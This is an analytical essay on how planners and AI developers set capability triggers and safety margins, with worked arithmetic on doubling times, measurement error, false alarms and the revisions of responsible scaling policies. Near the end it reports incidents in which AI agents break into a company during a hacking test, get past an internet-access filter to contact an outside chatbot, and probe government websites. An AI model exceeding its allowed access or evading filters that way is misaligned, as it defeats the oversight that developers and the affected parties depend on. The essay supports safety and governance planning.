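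Since nobody knows the doubling time, the planner has to choose a margin that may be wrong. Suppose she considers the three rates equally likely and uses the margin of 8. If the horizon doubles every seven months, her safeguard will be ready about nine months early, and if it doubles every 89 days, the safeguard will be about three months late. If being a day late is no worse than being a day early, a margin of 3.3 does just as well as 8. If being a day late is more than about four times as bad as being a day early, she should use 17. Uncertainty about the doubling time is therefore a reason for an earlier trigger only when being late is worse than being early, as it usually is for a dangerous capability.

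The formula also assumes steady growth. A horizon that doubles every four months grows eightfold in a year. If that growth sped up just after the trigger by a factor of 1.9, the speed-up METR estimated for Anthropic's capability index, the horizon would grow 52-fold in a year instead.

### Measurement error and false alarms

The planner sees a test result, which may be lower than the system's real ability. METR's interval for Claude Mythos Preview implies a standard deviation of about 0.7 doublings. For a 90% chance that the measured figure reaches the trigger by the time the real one does, she has to lower the trigger by about 0.9 doublings, which raises the margin from a factor of 8 to about 15.

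She also has to allow for the time between tests. If evaluators test every six months, the ability may pass the trigger the day after a test, so she should add six months to the lead time. With a four-month doubling time, that alone raises the margin from 8 to 23. With both corrections, the trigger is about four hours, only slightly above METR's estimate for GPT-5 in 2025.

A trigger that low will often start the action long before it is needed, and may start it for systems that never become dangerous. Suppose one new model in 20 is dangerous, and a test raises the alarm for 90% of dangerous models and 10% of harmless ones. Only 32% of the alarms will be for dangerous models. If responding to a dangerous model prevents a $50 million loss, the planner should still act on every alarm when the response costs $1 million, but not when it costs $20 million.

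A second test with the same accuracy would help. Among models that fail both, 81% are dangerous, provided the tests don't share the same faults. But requiring a model to fail both misses 19% of dangerous models instead of 10%, and the second test takes time. A planner can respond to the first alarm with a mild measure, such as restricting who may use the model, and save a more disruptive one for when the second test confirms it. This also helps keep officials from losing patience with false alarms, since people who have twice shut something down for no reason may ignore the third warning.

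### Triggers for governments

In their RAND report, Sarma and colleagues give two examples of developments that should make governments reconsider plans based on slow AI progress. One is an AI system independently completing software projects that last several weeks. The other is AI systems substantially automating more than half of AI research.

Both need more detail before anyone could apply them. A system might complete two-week projects half the time or nine times in ten, and it could reach those two success rates many months apart. "Substantially automated" is even harder to define. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic employees using its most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, yet METR found that the company's models were improving only about twice as fast as before. The employees' estimates would suggest that automation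 was nearly complete, while the improvement in the models suggests a much smaller effect.

Sarma and colleagues also advise against letting such indicators trigger a response automatically. AI systems have passed professional exams and saturated tests meant to last for years, but no single milestone changed policy dramatically. They argue that thresholds are hard to specify in advance, that people dispute their significance once they are reached, and that the right response depends on circumstances nobody can foresee. They would instead use the indicators to structure a continuing assessment with frequent reviews, because annual ones would be too slow if AI transforms society in the late 2020s.

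Leaving the response undecided makes sense for a measure such as halting all training of large models, where a faulty test could do enormous damage. But a government that leaves every response undecided until the trigger fires will need extra time to debate before it acts. If capability doubles every four months, three months of debate requires a margin 1.7 times as large. A reasonable compromise is to fix a default response that takes effect on a set date unless a named official cancels it and publishes the reasons.

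### Triggers in developers' safety frameworks

AI developers have also set triggers for changing their plans. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) tied each dangerous capability level to a set of safeguards. If the company couldn't show that a model was sufficiently far below a level, it would "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold". OpenAI took the same approach to ChatGPT Agent's biological capabilities in July 2025, and in February 2026 it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as having High cybersecurity capability as a precaution.

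Under such a rule, the better a developer's tests are, the longer it can wait to add safeguards, which gives it a reason to test well. But once a test has saturated, the developer can't use it to clear any model, so the safeguards will apply to harmless models too.

OpenAI announced that Astra had reached its Critical level for cybersecurity less than seven months after it rated GPT-5.3-Codex High as a precaution. If the safeguards for a Critical model take a year to build, a developer that starts work on them when a model reaches High will finish too late.

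Anthropic's 2025 policy also included an explicit margin for its two levels of automated AI research, the lower of which was the ability to replace an entry-level researcher. The company considered both levels ruled out for any model that couldn't do a wide range of software tasks lasting two to eight hours. If an entry-level researcher's work consists of month-long projects (a rough guess), the length of tasks a model can do would have to double about 4.4 times to get there from eight hours. This would take 17 months if the length doubles every four months and 13 months if it doubles every 89 days, so the margin looks reasonable for safeguards that take a year to put in place.

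The same policy required a full assessment when a model reached four times the effective compute of the last one assessed, or when six months of improvements in elicitation had accumulated. Effective compute is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. In an example from a later version of the policy, it grows ninefold in a normal year. At that rate, a fourfold increase takes about seven and a half months, so the six-month limit comes first. If progress doubled in speed, the fourfold increase would take less than four months. Testing would have become more frequent as AI progress sped up, as the margin formula suggests it should.

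In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, Anthropic says that earlier or more easily measured thresholds, with less demanding safeguards, may be sensible. The policy's threshold for automated AI research has no such checkpoint before it. Anthropic also says it can't yet give highly specific detail about which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed a threshold.

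One reason for the vagueness is that the old measurements no longer work. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the company's second report on the risks of its models, notes that the company's best task-based tests of research ability have saturated. Evaluators can't reliably tell when a 21-hour trigger has been reached if, as with METR's old suite, their measurements are unreliable above 16 hours.

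Developers can ask their staff instead, but METR (2026) found serious faults in Anthropic's survey of its employees when it reviewed the first risk report in May. The sample was small, and earlier METR research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the chance that AI would greatly speed up research before fully automating it, which a trigger that waits for full automation would miss.

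In an adaptive plan, the response can fail as well as the trigger. According to the blog post, Anthropic disclosed in August that the filters meant to stop its models from helping with chemical and biological weapons had contained a gap for eleven months before the company noticed. Reviews of an adaptive plan should therefore check whether the safeguards already in place are working.

### The threshold Anthropic reached in November

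Anthropic's current policy covers the possibility that automation will have large effects before it is complete. The company reaches its threshold for automated AI research if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also reaches the threshold if it observes or expects AI progress at twice the normal rate and automation plausibly accounts for much of the increase. Twice the normal rate means two years' progress in one, so if effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, it would have to grow 81-fold in that time.

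On 10 November 2026, Anthropic announced in a stock-market filing that it had reached this threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article, compares three versions of the filing. In October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had occurred. A week later, it added that this had already happened. The November version contained the announcement, which Anthropic based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones.

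Acting on expectations is right, because by the time benchmark scores show faster progress, the research behind it is already months old. But outsiders can't check an expectation without seeing the forecasts. Zinner notes that forecasts for future models are among the material that Anthropic's redactions kept METR from publishing. The filing doesn't identify the models or give the size or timing of the expected acceleration.

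Even the observed acceleration was too close to the threshold of 2 to tell whether Anthropic had crossed it. In its August risk report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. METR later reviewed the unredacted version and calculated that the company's own figures implied 1.97. The interval around METR's later estimate is far too wide to distinguish 1.97 from 2. METR considered it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by July, but most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it hadn't. In November, METR's Ajeya Cotra wrote in a comment quoted by thezvi that the company appeared to have crossed it. With a measurement this uncertain, people will argue about whether a trigger at exactly 2 has been reached. A lower trigger, such as 1.5, would have left time for that argument.

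Anthropic's next steps are also less definite than the word "threshold" suggests. Its planned measures include logging all critical AI development work and having AI search the logs for security threats, including suspicious behaviour by staff or other AI systems. It also plans ambitious security research. In April, seven months before it announced that it had reached the threshold, Anthropic reported that it had launched these research projects. The margin formula implies that such work should start early. The policy recommends stronger safeguards for the whole industry, such as protecting a model even from malicious employees with the highest access, but Anthropic doesn't promise to adopt them on its own. In the filing, it wrote that it was still "evaluating the implications".

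### When a developer changes the rule

In 2025, Anthropic described its policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Williams and Freund describe this in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* as a commitment to pause development. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the unconditional pledge.

Anthropic's reason is that the risk to society depends on what every developer does. If one paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic admits that this situation hasn't arisen yet. It now promises to follow the stronger recommendations only where it can be confident that relevant competitors are doing the same.

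The argument has some force, since a pledge that a company would abandon under pressure is worth little. But Anthropic already had competitors when it made the original pledge, and a government that had counted on a pause would have had to replace it at short notice. The new condition also depends on Anthropic's own judgement of its rivals, which outsiders can check much less easily than whether the company has paused.

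Developers can revise a policy without weakening it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for automated AI research among the changes since the previous report, and METR's criticism in May had shown why the subject needed attention. Still, Anthropic published five versions of its policy between February and July. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi expects developers to modify or ignore a threshold when a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to act when a model is obviously risky but hasn't technically crossed it. He would prefer them to honour thresholds even in cases that don't seem to count, because otherwise a commitment means little.

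OpenAI's pauses in 2026 fit the more hopeful part of that prediction. In July, its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its latest models' training for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. On 20 September, an agent in training got past a filter on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run and said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use involving its most capable models until it was confident in additional safeguards. Some news reports linked the pause instead to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer.

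So a leading developer can stop even with competitors close behind, which weakens the claim that unilateral pauses are unrealistic. However, the pauses followed incidents, and OpenAI decided for itself how long they should last. Waiting for an incident leaves no safety margin, so it works for dangers that begin with small, recoverable failures, as these did, but not for one whose first failure is catastrophic. A government also can't plan around such pauses, because it can't know what would cause the next one.

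A planner outside these companies should therefore ask who measures the trigger and who can change it. A government could require developers to give an independent evaluator access to their unreleased models and to give notice before weakening a threshold. The notice period should be long enough for the government to put its own safeguards in place.

### Preparing for a fast 2027 and a slow one

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz considers a plan bad if it assumes more time than very rapid AI progress in 2027 would allow. He also considers a plan bad if it assumes that the crucial events will happen in 2027 and has no fallback if they don't. He adds that small changes in how fast AI progress accelerates can greatly change when things happen, so planners shouldn't expect to find out early whether the crucial events will happen in 2027.

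A government that will hire its first evaluators in 2028 will be too late if AI capabilities advance quickly. A charity that spends its whole endowment in 2027 will have no money left if they advance slowly, and an emergency law that expires at the end of that year with no way to renew it will lapse too soon. An adaptive plan can work in both cases if it starts with the quickest measures and saves money for later.

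A plan also needs triggers for doing less, which planners easily forget. Suppose a government has expanded its emergency staff because the time horizon was doubling every four months. It could decide now to review that expansion if the measured horizon grows by less than one doubling in a year. At the old rate the horizon would double three times, and measurement error as large as METR's for Mythos Preview would make that growth look like less than one doubling only about 2% of the time. The evaluators would have to use tests that still contain tasks the systems fail, because a saturated test could make continued progress look like a slowdown.

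Some goals may have no plan that passes this test. Mowshowitz writes that he hasn't seen a plan that would make superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) likely to go well if a company builds it in 2027. He concludes that people need more time, which is an argument for slowing development. That proposal needs the same test, including against the possibility that progress would have been slow anyway and the slowdown would delay useful technology for nothing.

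How much a planner should do to pass the test depends on the probabilities she assigns. Mowshowitz thinks an AI able to take over AI research in 2027 is only somewhat less likely than not, so he would make large sacrifices to be ready for it. Someone who puts the chance at 2% can reasonably do much less. She might still pass with a drafted emergency law, a list of evaluators she could borrow from other agencies, and a budget she can move without waiting for the next financial year, because the test doesn't require a plan to do equally well in both cases.
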